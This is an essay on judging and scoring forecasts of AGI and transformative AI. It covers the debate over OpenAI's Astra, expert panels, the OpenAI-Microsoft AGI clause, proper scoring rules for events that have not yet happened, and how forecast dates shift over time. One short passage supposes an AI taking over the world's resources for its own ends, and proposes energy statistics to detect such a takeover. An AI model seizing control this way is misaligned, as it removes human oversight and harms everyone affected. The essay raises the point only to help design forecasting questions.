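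In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after people had already published forecasts about it. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on that tier. A forecaster who in 2025 expected a slower rise was predicting scores on a test where a model could lose a point for a correct solution. She may have been wrong about AI anyway, but it's no longer clear which version should be used to score her forecast.

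### Is Astra AGI?

In September 2026, people began arguing over whether AGI had arrived, the kind of dispute these tests were supposed to prevent. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought people would look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

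The case for calling Astra AGI rests on its range. Besides the puzzle games and the mathematics, it can lay out circuit boards, draft a tax return and operate ordinary office software, often faster than a person. On ARC-AGI-3, with the more generous harness, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. A sceptic in 2020 might well have accepted this list of abilities as a description of AGI.

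Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, didn't accept that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He said ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. ARC Prize itself said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and that it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the more basic objection that the public evidence can't establish AGI without a stable definition.

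Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still fail at things an eight-year-old finds easy, if nobody is paid to do them. Walsh was answering a stronger claim, that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. But showing that Astra meets the charter's definition would still take evidence about most paid work, which a launch with benchmark scores and demonstrations doesn't provide. Brockman may turn out to be right, but so far he has given outsiders little evidence to check.

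Huang's standard seems to be lower. R&D World reported that earlier in the year he had said AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Forrester, a research firm, thought Huang's post sounded like marketing, but it also accused Marcus of changing his criteria. Marcus had helped to develop a published definition of AGI, then argued from ten requirements in a bet of his, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

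Almost everyone in the dispute had a stake in the answer. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh said that it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia had supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Marcus had his bet and a long public record of scepticism. Forecasters have a motive as well. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that people who had predicted AGI by a given year could avoid admitting a mistake by calling that year's best model AGI. It recommended ARC-AGI-3, among other tests, as a reminder of how far off AGI was, but that test no longer serves this purpose.

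Brockman's remarks didn't settle either Metaculus question, though they might have come close. The rules accept a developer's "confident credible statement" that its system satisfies the conditions, even without a demonstration. Brockman talked about AGI but didn't mention the conditions involving a model Ferrari and Montezuma's Revenge. Both questions were still open more than seven weeks later.

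### Fixed criteria or a panel

If fixed conditions become outdated, one alternative is to ask a group of experts at the time whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, took this approach in a spring 2026 survey. It asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80%. Assuming that most panelists do come to agree, the experts' median year for this was 2050. Because of that assumption, someone who holds both numbers gives only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of agreement by 2050, and her overall median is later.

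A panel can take account of things that nobody thought of when the question opened. It can ignore a faulty answer key, or refuse to be impressed by a system that a company trained for the exam. The cost is that forecasters must now predict the judges as well as the technology. If E is the event and "yes" is the panel's ruling, then

P(yes) = P(E) × P(yes | E) + P(not E) × P(yes | not E).

Suppose Ana, who gave a 40% chance of arrival within three years, thinks the panel would recognise a real arrival 80% of the time and would wrongly announce one 20% of the time if there had been none. She should then put the chance that the panel announces an arrival at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it does, the chance that the event happened is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. Fixed conditions can produce the same two kinds of error, but anyone can study their wording in advance, whereas we can only guess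 how a panel will be inclined to judge in 2040.

The choice of panelists can also affect the result. The researchers in the Cybernews survey would have voted against saying that AGI already exists, but a panel drawn from AI companies might have decided differently. One trader wouldn't bet in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because agreement among industry experts was to decide the result, and he considered them biased. The institute's panel has a different weakness in that its members have forecast the date themselves, so when they vote on whether AGI exists, they will also be judging their own forecasts.

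OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft only until AGI, so someone had to decide when AGI had arrived. The companies tried more than one method, with a great deal of money at stake. The Information reported in 2024 that they had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems had the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause from 2019 onwards. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, though "ability to generate" leaves room for argument. Profit also has little to do with AGI, since a company can make $100 billion from a good search engine.

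In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the claim, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, which is a good argument for an outside judge. But the announcement didn't name the panelists or give a definition of AGI for them to apply.

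The panel seems never to have ruled on anything. Under an agreement amended in April 2026, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI's text no longer mentions a panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman seemed to confirm this in September, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to a report that Siegler quotes, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". When OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, less than a year after the company had agreed to let outsiders check such a claim, apparently nobody was responsible for checking it.

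| What decides | Precision | Relevance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's conditions | high, except for the Turing tests | falls as AI changes | fairly good, but a developer's statement can be enough |
| $100 billion in profits | fairly high | low | the two companies wrote it for themselves |
| Vote of the forecasting panel | low until the vote | high | no contract depends on it, but members rule on their own forecasts |
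| Panel in the 2025 agreement | unknown, with no public definition | potentially high | promised, but without published names |

Metaculus combines written criteria with human judges. If people dispute whether a system meets the weak question's conditions, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. For the question with the model Ferrari, such a committee can settle the matter even without a demonstration. This gives some protection against absurd results, but a forecaster who has studied every condition may still be judged wrong because of the opinions of two people whose names she doesn't know. The combination seems better than either method alone when the criteria decide most cases and the judges deal only with what the author failed to foresee.

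### What the judges may not see

Even honest judges with good criteria need public evidence, and the most capable systems may not be public. Metaculus dates a system from the day people outside the company can read about it. If a laboratory uses a system internally from January and announces it in September, the official date is September, and a forecaster who said "by June" is marked wrong even though she was right about the technology. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for models intended only for research or internal use. OpenAI released Astra but limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so most outsiders still can't judge the full system. Judging it would take an employee's access and the company's permission to publish the findings.

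Judging by economic effects creates a longer delay. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors did not react to Huang's announcement. They may not have believed him, or they may have believed him but expected the profits to take years. Metaculus has asked how fast the world economy will grow five years after AGI. In October the median forecast, from only 35 people, was about 7.4% a year, but a quarter of the probability lay below 3.4%, which is close to ordinary growth. If growth is that low, a judge who looked at the economy five years after AGI would see nothing unusual.

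Nobody can confirm a change as large as transformative AI in the year it begins, so judges might not be able to score a forecast of transformative AI by 2028 until well into the 2030s. They would then have to decide whether it arrived when somebody built the system or when the system changed the world. Those dates could be a decade apart, and most forecasters don't say which they mean.

Some outcomes would leave nobody alive to decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus also asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the forecast is 1%. No forecaster can lose points for answering that question too low. The same problem can distort ordinary forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to AGI arriving by some date with people still alive to score her, 10% to its arriving and killing everyone, and 60% to its not arriving. She believes the chance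 of arrival is 40%, but she will be scored only in the 90% of cases where people survive. AGI arrives in a third of those, so even a proper scoring rule gives her the best expected score for saying 33%.

Question writers can reduce the problem by choosing a measure that would still work if humans lost control to AI. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by a group of forecasters, recommends Matthew Barnett's question of when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. If AI seized the world's resources for its own ends, measured economic output might collapse, but energy use would probably still soar. Energy statistics would then reflect a takeover that GDP might miss, provided someone was still publishing them.

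## Scoring a forecast before the event occurs

Even a well-written question can take many years to resolve. Ben, for example, places half of his probability more than sixteen years away. Medical statisticians have the same problem, because a trial often ends while many of its patients are still alive. Forecasters can use the methods those statisticians developed to score predictions before all the outcomes are known.

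### Outcomes that have not come yet

An outcome is right-censored if all we know is that the event had not happened by a certain date. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who is still alive when the study ends. If T is the arrival date and c is the date on which we check, we learn T when T ≤ c, and otherwise only that T > c. For an AI milestone that hasn't arrived, c is today. Each year without an arrival is still slight evidence against anyone who thought that year likely.

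Scoring only the forecasts whose event has arrived can make a forecaster seem to expect events too late, even when she doesn't. Suppose Ana, who gave 40% within three years, 65% within six and 85% within sixteen, had made the same forecast for 100 different milestones, and that her probabilities were exactly right. After three years, about 40 of the milestones would have arrived, all before her median of 4.2 years. A reader who looked only at those 40 would conclude that she always expects things too late. If she had been far too optimistic and only 10 had arrived, all 10 would still have come before her median, and the reader would reach the same conclusion.

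Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this kind of selection in tests of AI forecasters. Researchers often run these tests on old questions with known answers. If the question of whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100 was resolved by 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset gave away their answers in this way, and at least 10% in another.

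Their remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. "Will it arrive within six years?" can get a "yes" in year 5 but can't get a "no" until the end of year 6. To keep the record fair, we leave it out until then, even if the event has already happened. At the end of year 5 we can score "within five years" instead, because both answers are possible by then.

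### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only when the event occurs also encourages forecasters to always predict it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that the public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeal.

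Lerch and colleagues showed this with a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" made the same forecasts but added 2.5 to every one, on a scale where outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

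Probabilities are open to the same abuse. Suppose people will look up Ana's three-year forecast only if the event arrives. She believes the chance is 40% and reports p. There is a 60% chance that nobody checks, and a 40% chance that she gets a Brier score of (1 − p)². Her expected penalty is therefore

0.4 × (1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 1, so she should announce that the event is certain. If people look up only the misses, her expected penalty is 0.6 × p² and she should say 0%. Lerch and colleagues cite a general result that covers both cases: multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this looks to a forecaster who exaggerates. While the event stays away, nobody evaluates the forecast and no harm is done, but if it comes, the forecaster benefits greatly.

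Someone who predicts every January that AGI will arrive that year will be right in the year it does, and will probably become famous if people notice only the successful forecast. Critics who collect only failed dates reward people for never predicting anything. Selecting forecasts by what they said, for example by checking every forecast above 50%, avoids both problems because the choice doesn't depend on what happened.

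### The log score so far

For forecasts of an arrival date, the log score has two cases:

- If the event has arrived, the score is ln(the probability given to the period in which it came).
- If it hasn't arrived by date c, the score is ln(1 − F(c)), where F(c) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by then.

Everyone must use the same periods, chosen beforehand, because a wider period contains more probability and so gives a better score. Here the periods are years 1–3 and 4–6. After three years without the event, Ana scores ln 0.60 and Ben scores ln 0.95. If the event then occurs in years 4–6, it falls in a period to which Ana gave 65 − 40 = 25% and Ben gave 15 − 5 = 10%.

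| Log score (higher is better) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival after 3 years | ln 0.60 = −0.51 | ln 0.95 = −0.05 |
| Arrival in years 4–6 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | ln 0.10 = −2.30 |
| No arrival after 6 years | ln 0.35 = −1.05 | ln 0.85 = −0.16 |

Ben leads after three years, but Ana overtakes him if the event comes in the next three. The early scores still count towards the totals. By the end of year 3, Ana had 60 points of probability left, and 25 of them were on years 4 to 6. If she keeps to her original curve, her chance of arrival in that period is now 25/60, or about 42%. Ben's is 10/95, or about 11%. Then

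Ana: ln 0.60 + ln(0.25/0.60) = −0.51 − 0.88 = −1.39
Ben: ln 0.95 + ln(0.10/0.95) = −0.05 − 2.25 = −2.30

Each forecast's total score is its interim score plus its score for the later period. Scoring the forecasts every three years and adding up the results gives the same total as waiting for the event, so scoring early loses no accuracy.

However, we learn very little from who leads before the event, because whoever gave the lower probability of arrival by now must be ahead. A sceptic who gives 0% for every date has a perfect score of 0 until the event occurs and a score of minus infinity afterwards. The size of the gap is more informative than the order, and the gap between Ana and Ben is only 0.46.

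Interim scores also require more numbers than most forecasters publish. In 2016 Karnofsky gave a probability of transformative AI within twenty years but none for ten years, so nobody can score him in 2026 without guessing the rest of his curve. Scoring Ana after four years poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A straight line between her published numbers puts her at 48.3% by then, for a score of ln 0.517 = −0.66. A simple formula in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) avoids the guess by using the probability that the event still hasn't happened by the end of the current period. That would give Ana ln 0.35 = −1.05, as if six years had passed. The error shrinks as the periods get shorter, and Yanagisawa's experiments suggested using more than 16 of them. Forecasters could avoid most of this problem by publishing a probability for every year.

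### Brier scores at one date or at every date

A Brier score needs yes-or-no questions, so we have to turn the arrival date into a series of them. Suppose again that the event comes in years 4 to 6.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years? No | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Within 6 years? Yes | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225 | (1 − 0.15)² = 0.7225 |
| Total | 0.2825 | 0.725 |

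Ana is ahead again. Unlike the log score, the total depends on how we phrase the questions. If the second question were "Given that it didn't come in the first three years, will it come in the next three?", Ana's answer would be 42% and her score 0.34 instead of 0.1225. The total also depends on which dates we choose, because adding early questions gives more weight to the years in which Ben looks good.

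The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, removes the choice of dates by asking the question for every date. Let o(t) be 0 for dates before the arrival and 1 from the arrival onwards. Cut off at date c, the score is

CRPS up to c = ∫₀ᶜ (F(t) − o(t))² dt,

which adds up the Brier scores for all dates from the start of the forecast to c. Lower is better. Before the event, forecasters pay for having thought it would already have happened. After it, they pay for having thought it would not.

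This calculation for Ana and Ben assumes straight lines between their published probabilities. After three years without the event, Ana's total is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.0025. (These equal their Brier scores only because the period is three years long.) If the event then occurs at the end of year 5, Ana's total at the end of year 6 is 0.79 and Ben's is 0.77. The lower total puts Ben very slightly ahead, although the log score and the two Brier questions both put Ana well ahead.

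Ben does well on the CRPS because it penalizes Ana for five years of expecting the event too soon and him for only one year of expecting it too late. That year accounts for 0.75 of his 0.77. If the event had come a year earlier, Ana would have done better, with 0.74 to Ben's 1.57. Neither score is wrong, because they measure different things. The log score depends only on the probability given to the period in which the event came, while the CRPS also depends on how far off the forecaster was and for how long.

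AI that has arrived by year 5 has also arrived by every later date, so Ana's supporters might ask to extend the score to year 16, which would give her 1.44 and Ben 5.43. That would be fair if everyone had agreed on year 16 at the start, but extending the score only when the event arrives brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who expects a check in year 6 would be penalized for low probabilities at later dates if the event came early, but would not be rewarded for them if it didn't, so they would do best to claim that arrival by year 6 was certain.

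Other researchers had proposed this scoring method under the name survival-CRPS and claimed that it was proper. Rindt and colleagues showed that it isn't by constructing an example in which a false distribution scored 1.646 and the true one scored 3.884, where lower is better.

### Which scores stay proper

Rindt and colleagues also proved that the log score for censored outcomes is proper. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) explain the more general principle of censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome before scoring it. At the end of year 3, nobody can yet check how Ana divided her remaining 60% among later dates, so we merge that 60% into a single outcome, "not yet", and apply an ordinary proper score. The same approach works for Brier scores and the CRPS if the cut-off date is fixed.

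| Score | Is it proper while the event may still be to come? |
|---|---|
| Log score with a "not yet" outcome | yes |
| Brier score for a date that has passed | yes |
| CRPS up to a date fixed beforehand | yes |
| Survival-CRPS | no |
| Brier or ranked probability score with weights for censored cases | only if the weights are correct |

The weights in the last row come from medicine, where patients leave a study at different times and for reasons that may be related to their health. Rindt and colleagues showed that when the weights don't account for those reasons, a common weighted version of the Brier score can give a false distribution a better score than the true one. Yanagisawa proved that his versions of the Brier and ranked probability scores are proper if the weights are right. But calculating the right weights requires the true distribution of the event, which is what forecasters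 are trying to predict. He concluded that, of the scores he studied, only the simple log score was usable for evaluating forecasts.

One could fill in the missing weights from the forecast itself, but then the forecast affects its own score. Jonkers and colleagues tried this in simulations. In one that included rival forecasts built to exploit this weakness, the weighted Brier and ranked probability scores placed the true distribution last of five. People comparing AI timelines can usually avoid the problem, because every forecast of the same milestone has the same cut-off date and so needs no weights.

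Scorers still have to choose the cut-off date without regard to how AI is going. If a critic publishes a scorecard only when progress seems to have stalled, the date of the check carries information about the event, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only the years up to the cut-off. Two people who agree about the first three years but disagree completely about the next thirty will get identical scores at the end of year 3. Three years of outcomes can't test Ben's 50% forecast for sixteen years, so judging that number now requires a method that doesn't depend on the outcome.

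### Dates on a forecasting site

Metaculus, the site with the two questions about general AI, also uses log scores. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the site scores a forecast on a date question by the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the day the event happened. It adds a thin uniform layer to every curve so that nobody can score minus infinity. If the event doesn't happen within the question's date range, the site scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question, using the probability the forecaster left for dates beyond the range. This is the log score's "not yet" case, but forecasters get that score only when the question resolves, which will take decades if the question covers several decades and the event doesn't happen in that time.

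Metaculus says it chose the log score because it is more sensitive than the Brier score to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and predicting consequential events in that range is one of the site's main goals. It also considered a score like the CRPS, which gives a forecast credit for being close to the outcome. Many users found it counterintuitive that the existing score didn't do this, but users were fairly evenly split in a survey, and the site kept the existing score.

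Metaculus lets forecasters change their predictions at any time, so it averages each person's score over the life of the question. Forecasters could exploit this too. Its example is a question about whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. A forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first and lower the number later. If the landing came early, only the high predictions would count, and if it never came, the later low ones would reduce the penalty. To prevent this, the site gives everyone a score of zero for the time between an early "yes" and the planned closing date. Forecasters who were right sometimes complain that their score is small, but without the zeros they would do better by exaggerating early on.

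### How little one miss proves

If three years pass without an arrival, the evidence favours Ben by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. This likelihood ratio contains the same information as the gap of 0.46 between their log scores, which is its logarithm. A more complex formula would add little. Lerch and colleagues cite Neyman and Pearson's theorem that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test distinguishes two fully specified forecasts better than one based on the likelihood ratio.

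Suppose a reader starts out trusting Ana and Ben equally and wants odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence, before siding with Ben. She needs n misses of this size, where

(0.95/0.60)ⁿ ≥ 20, so n ≥ ln 20 / 0.46 ≈ 6.5.

That means seven misses on unrelated events. A single arrival within three years would favour Ana by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1, which cancels out more than four misses. Arrival in years 4 to 6 would favour her by only 2.5 to 1 overall, because she didn't give that period a high probability either.

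A short forecasting record can owe a lot to luck. When Metaculus tried ranking users by their average score, those at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. The site now treats users with fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones. No forecaster can build up 40 results on the arrival of transformative AI.

### Several dates for one event

Ana cannot produce seven independent misses quickly by forecasting the same milestone for several dates. Suppose she and Ben each give a probability that it arrives within one, two and three years, on straight lines up to their published numbers, and nothing arrives. Taken separately, the three misses favour Ben by 1.13, 1.32 and 1.58 to 1. Multiplying these ratios gives about 2.4 to 1, but the correct ratio is still 1.58 to 1, because a milestone that hasn't arrived within three years hasn't arrived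 within one or two either.

The mistake is larger with monthly deadlines. Multiplying the ratios for 36 monthly misses as though they were independent gives odds of more than 2,000 to 1 against Ana, from the same three years. To count each year once, we have to use the probability of an arrival in that year, given that none had come before. The ratios are then 1.13, 1.16 and 1.20, and their product is 1.58.

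Using different forecasters or different milestones doesn't solve the problem of having few independent outcomes to score. If five company heads all predict AGI by 2027 and it doesn't come, all five are wrong, but about the same event. Forecasts of an automated coder, an automated researcher and AGI describe three events, but all three forecasts could fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of computing power. In its tournaments, Metaculus typically adjusts the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others.

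Forecasters can also gain by gambling when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. If the forecaster picks a winner and answers every other question as if that result were certain, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score and a much better chance of finishing first than someone who answers honestly. A forecaster who answers thirty questions about AI as though fast progress were certain is making the same gamble, so getting all thirty right would be much weaker evidence of skill than if the questions were unrelated.

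## How a forecast date should move as time passes

Until an event happens, forecasters keep publishing new dates for it, and readers can check whether the new dates are consistent with the old ones. A forecaster who moves a date from 2028 to 2030 is sometimes admitting a mistake, but a later date can also follow from the original forecast without any change of mind.

### Later dates from the same forecast

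Ana's forecast gave 40% to arrival within three years, 65% within six and 85% within sixteen. If three years pass without an arrival, she has to discard the 40 points she had placed on those years and scale up the remaining 60 to make 100%. For any date c that has passed without the event, the rule is

P(T ≤ t | T > c) = (F(t) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)).

That gives the 42% chance of arrival by year 6 that we used to score her second period, down from 65% at the start. Her new median is the date by which she will have used up half of the remaining 60 points. Years 4 to 6 hold 25 points, and the ten years after that hold 20, or 2 a year, so she reaches 30 points at

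6 + 5/2 = year 8.5.

Her median was originally year 4.2, so it has moved 4.3 years later in three years. She hasn't changed her model and has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. Anyone could have worked out the new date on the day she published, because the new median is always the date when her original curve reaches the halfway point between F(c) and 100%, which here is 70%. The table gives the new medians for other years, using straight lines between her published numbers.

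| Years without arrival | Chance by year 6 | Median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | year 4.2 | 4.2 years |
| 1 | 60% | year 5.0 | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 52% | year 5.8 | 3.8 years |
| 3 | 42% | year 8.5 | 5.5 years |
| 6 | 0% | year 14.75 | 8.75 years |

In each of the first two years, Ana's median date slips by less than a year, so the event gets slightly nearer. In the third year it slips by 2.7 years, because the median passes year 6 and enters the long tail of her distribution. She has only 2 points on each year there, so removing a few points from the earliest years makes the median much later.

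A forecaster might have such a tail because she is unsure whether current methods are enough, in which case the event is close, or whether they lack something that will take decades to find. Each year that passes without the event makes the second possibility more likely. A reader asked the AI Futures Project forecasters whether another year of data should make them less uncertain about the date of an automated coder. They expected that it would on average, but said their uncertainty could easily grow if the date moved later, because the remaining probability would then be spread over more years.

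If a forecast has no long tail, the remaining wait need not grow as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 15% chance in every year that begins without it. Her median is ln 0.5 / ln 0.85, or about 4.3 years away, and she gives a 39% chance of arrival within three years and 62% within six, almost the same probabilities as Ana's. After three years without the event, her median is still 4.3 years away, now at year 7.3. She can say "about four years" every January without contradicting herself. If she were still saying it after twenty years, readers would have good reason to doubt the 15%, because it implied only a 4% chance of waiting that long.

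The wait can also shrink even as the forecast date moves later. Suppose someone is certain that the event will come within ten years and spreads her probability evenly over them. Her median starts at year 5. If four years pass without the event, her median moves to year 7, which is then three years away.

In all three cases the date moves later, and non-arrival alone can never bring a median forward. An earlier date therefore requires new evidence, a new method or a new definition. How fast the date should slip depends on how much probability the forecaster had placed on the present:

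years of slippage per year = (probability on this year) / (2 × probability on a year near the median),

with both probabilities taken from the original curve. In Ana's first year this is 13.3/(2 × 8.3), or 0.8. A forecaster who gave this year almost no chance should hardly move her date when it ends without an arrival.

### Probabilities for a fixed date

At the start, Ana already knows the two values that her probability of arrival by year 6 could take after three years, if she learns nothing else. It will be 100% if the event has come and 42% if it hasn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, they average out to what she says now:

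0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.417 = 0.65.

A coherent forecaster can't expect her probability that transformative AI will arrive by a fixed date to rise or fall on average. If she expected it to average 50% in three years' time, she would already have a reason to say 50% today. The same holds when news comes in along the way. Mathematicians call such a sequence of probabilities a martingale.

The rule applies to the average change, and the most likely change may still be in one direction. Ana, for example, has a 60% chance of seeing her probability fall. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives an example where the probability usually rises, in which a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Every day without a gaffe makes his victory a little more likely, and one gaffe reduces its probability to zero, so an observer can correctly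 raise her estimate every day for a month. The probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year falls while nothing happens and jumps to 100% if it arrives, so a long decline doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was biased.

Medians don't obey this rule. If Ana's event comes in the first three years, it comes after 1.5 years on average, assuming an even spread. Otherwise her median moves to year 8.5. The average of the two is

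0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.7,

well after the 4.2 she started with. She can expect her date to slip, say so in advance and still be coherent. A reader who wants to catch an incoherent forecaster should therefore look at her probabilities for a fixed date.

### A test for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much her uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

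Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities, a year apart, that AGI will exist by 2035: 0.40, 0.55, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20. Then

movement = 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.17
reduction in uncertainty = 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.08.

He has moved about twice as much as his gain in certainty would justify. Forecasters tend to move too much when they overreact to each piece of news or forget what they knew before it, and too little when they underreact.

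But this one series proves almost nothing, because the two quantities need to match only on average. Ana's forecasts are coherent, yet they fail the test if her event hasn't happened by the second forecast. Her probability then falls from 65% to 42%, a movement of 0.054, while her uncertainty rises by 0.016 because 42% is closer to an even chance. The quantities match only when we also count the 40% chance that the event happens, which would remove all her uncertainty. Expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are then both 0.082.

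For a single series that starts at 0.40, Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that a coherent forecaster's total movement will exceed about 2.6 at most 5% of the time. This bound is cautious. For a series that starts at 0.50, they can prove a limit of about 2.1 with a more complicated method, and they suspect the true limit is about 1.3. A movement of 0.17 is far below all of these limits. For pooling several series, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 18 series like the one above. Each series would have to concern a separate event, so 18 forecasts of AGI would not qualify.

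Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, which was enough data to detect excess movement. On average these forecasters moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. In a large betting market on sports, movement and learning were close to equal once the economists had removed very rapid price changes. AI forecasters may also move too much, but a handful of revisions is too few to establish that.

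Passing the test is also only weak evidence of good forecasting. Someone who says 40% every year, regardless of the news, passes until the deadline because his forecasts show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Someone who updates perfectly on a mistaken model of how AI works passes too. A single series with very little movement can't by itself prove that a forecaster is updating badly, because some kinds of evidence do arrive in tiny steps.

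The test also needs probabilities, but most AI forecasters publish dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, such as an expected price or date, can't be tested on its own, because any such series is highly likely under some coherent set of beliefs. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a jump from 0.01 to 0.99 is obviously large, but dates have no fixed range to judge a change against. Medians can be even more misleading. A forecaster who gives 51% to arrival around 2030 and 49% to arrival after 2060 has a median of about 2030. If she moves two percentage points from the earlier period to the later one, her median jumps by thirty years.

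### Two forecasters since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, as the project defines it. Few forecasters have compiled such a record, and this one includes the reasons the two gave. For the last row of each table, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, so the dates in that row were calculated by subtraction.

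| When | Kokotajlo's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | reconstructed from 30% by 2040 |
| early 2020 | 2050 | reconstructed from 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none listed |
| August 2021 | 2029 | none listed |
| December 2022 | 2027 | none listed, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
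| August 2025 | end of 2029 | a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | events slower than in the AI 2027 scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | none listed, but the group had just released a new model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | faster progress in coding than expected |

| When | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | close to Karnofsky's dates for transformative AI; thought people in AI safety leaned towards early dates |
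| July 2022 | 2050 | had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | forgotten; probably progress such as GPT-4 |
| mid-2024 | 2035 | forgotten; partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | early results from the group's model, and high scores on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2031 | the finished model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder |
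| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | early results from the next model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | that model, adjusted by judgment |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | faster progress in coding than expected |

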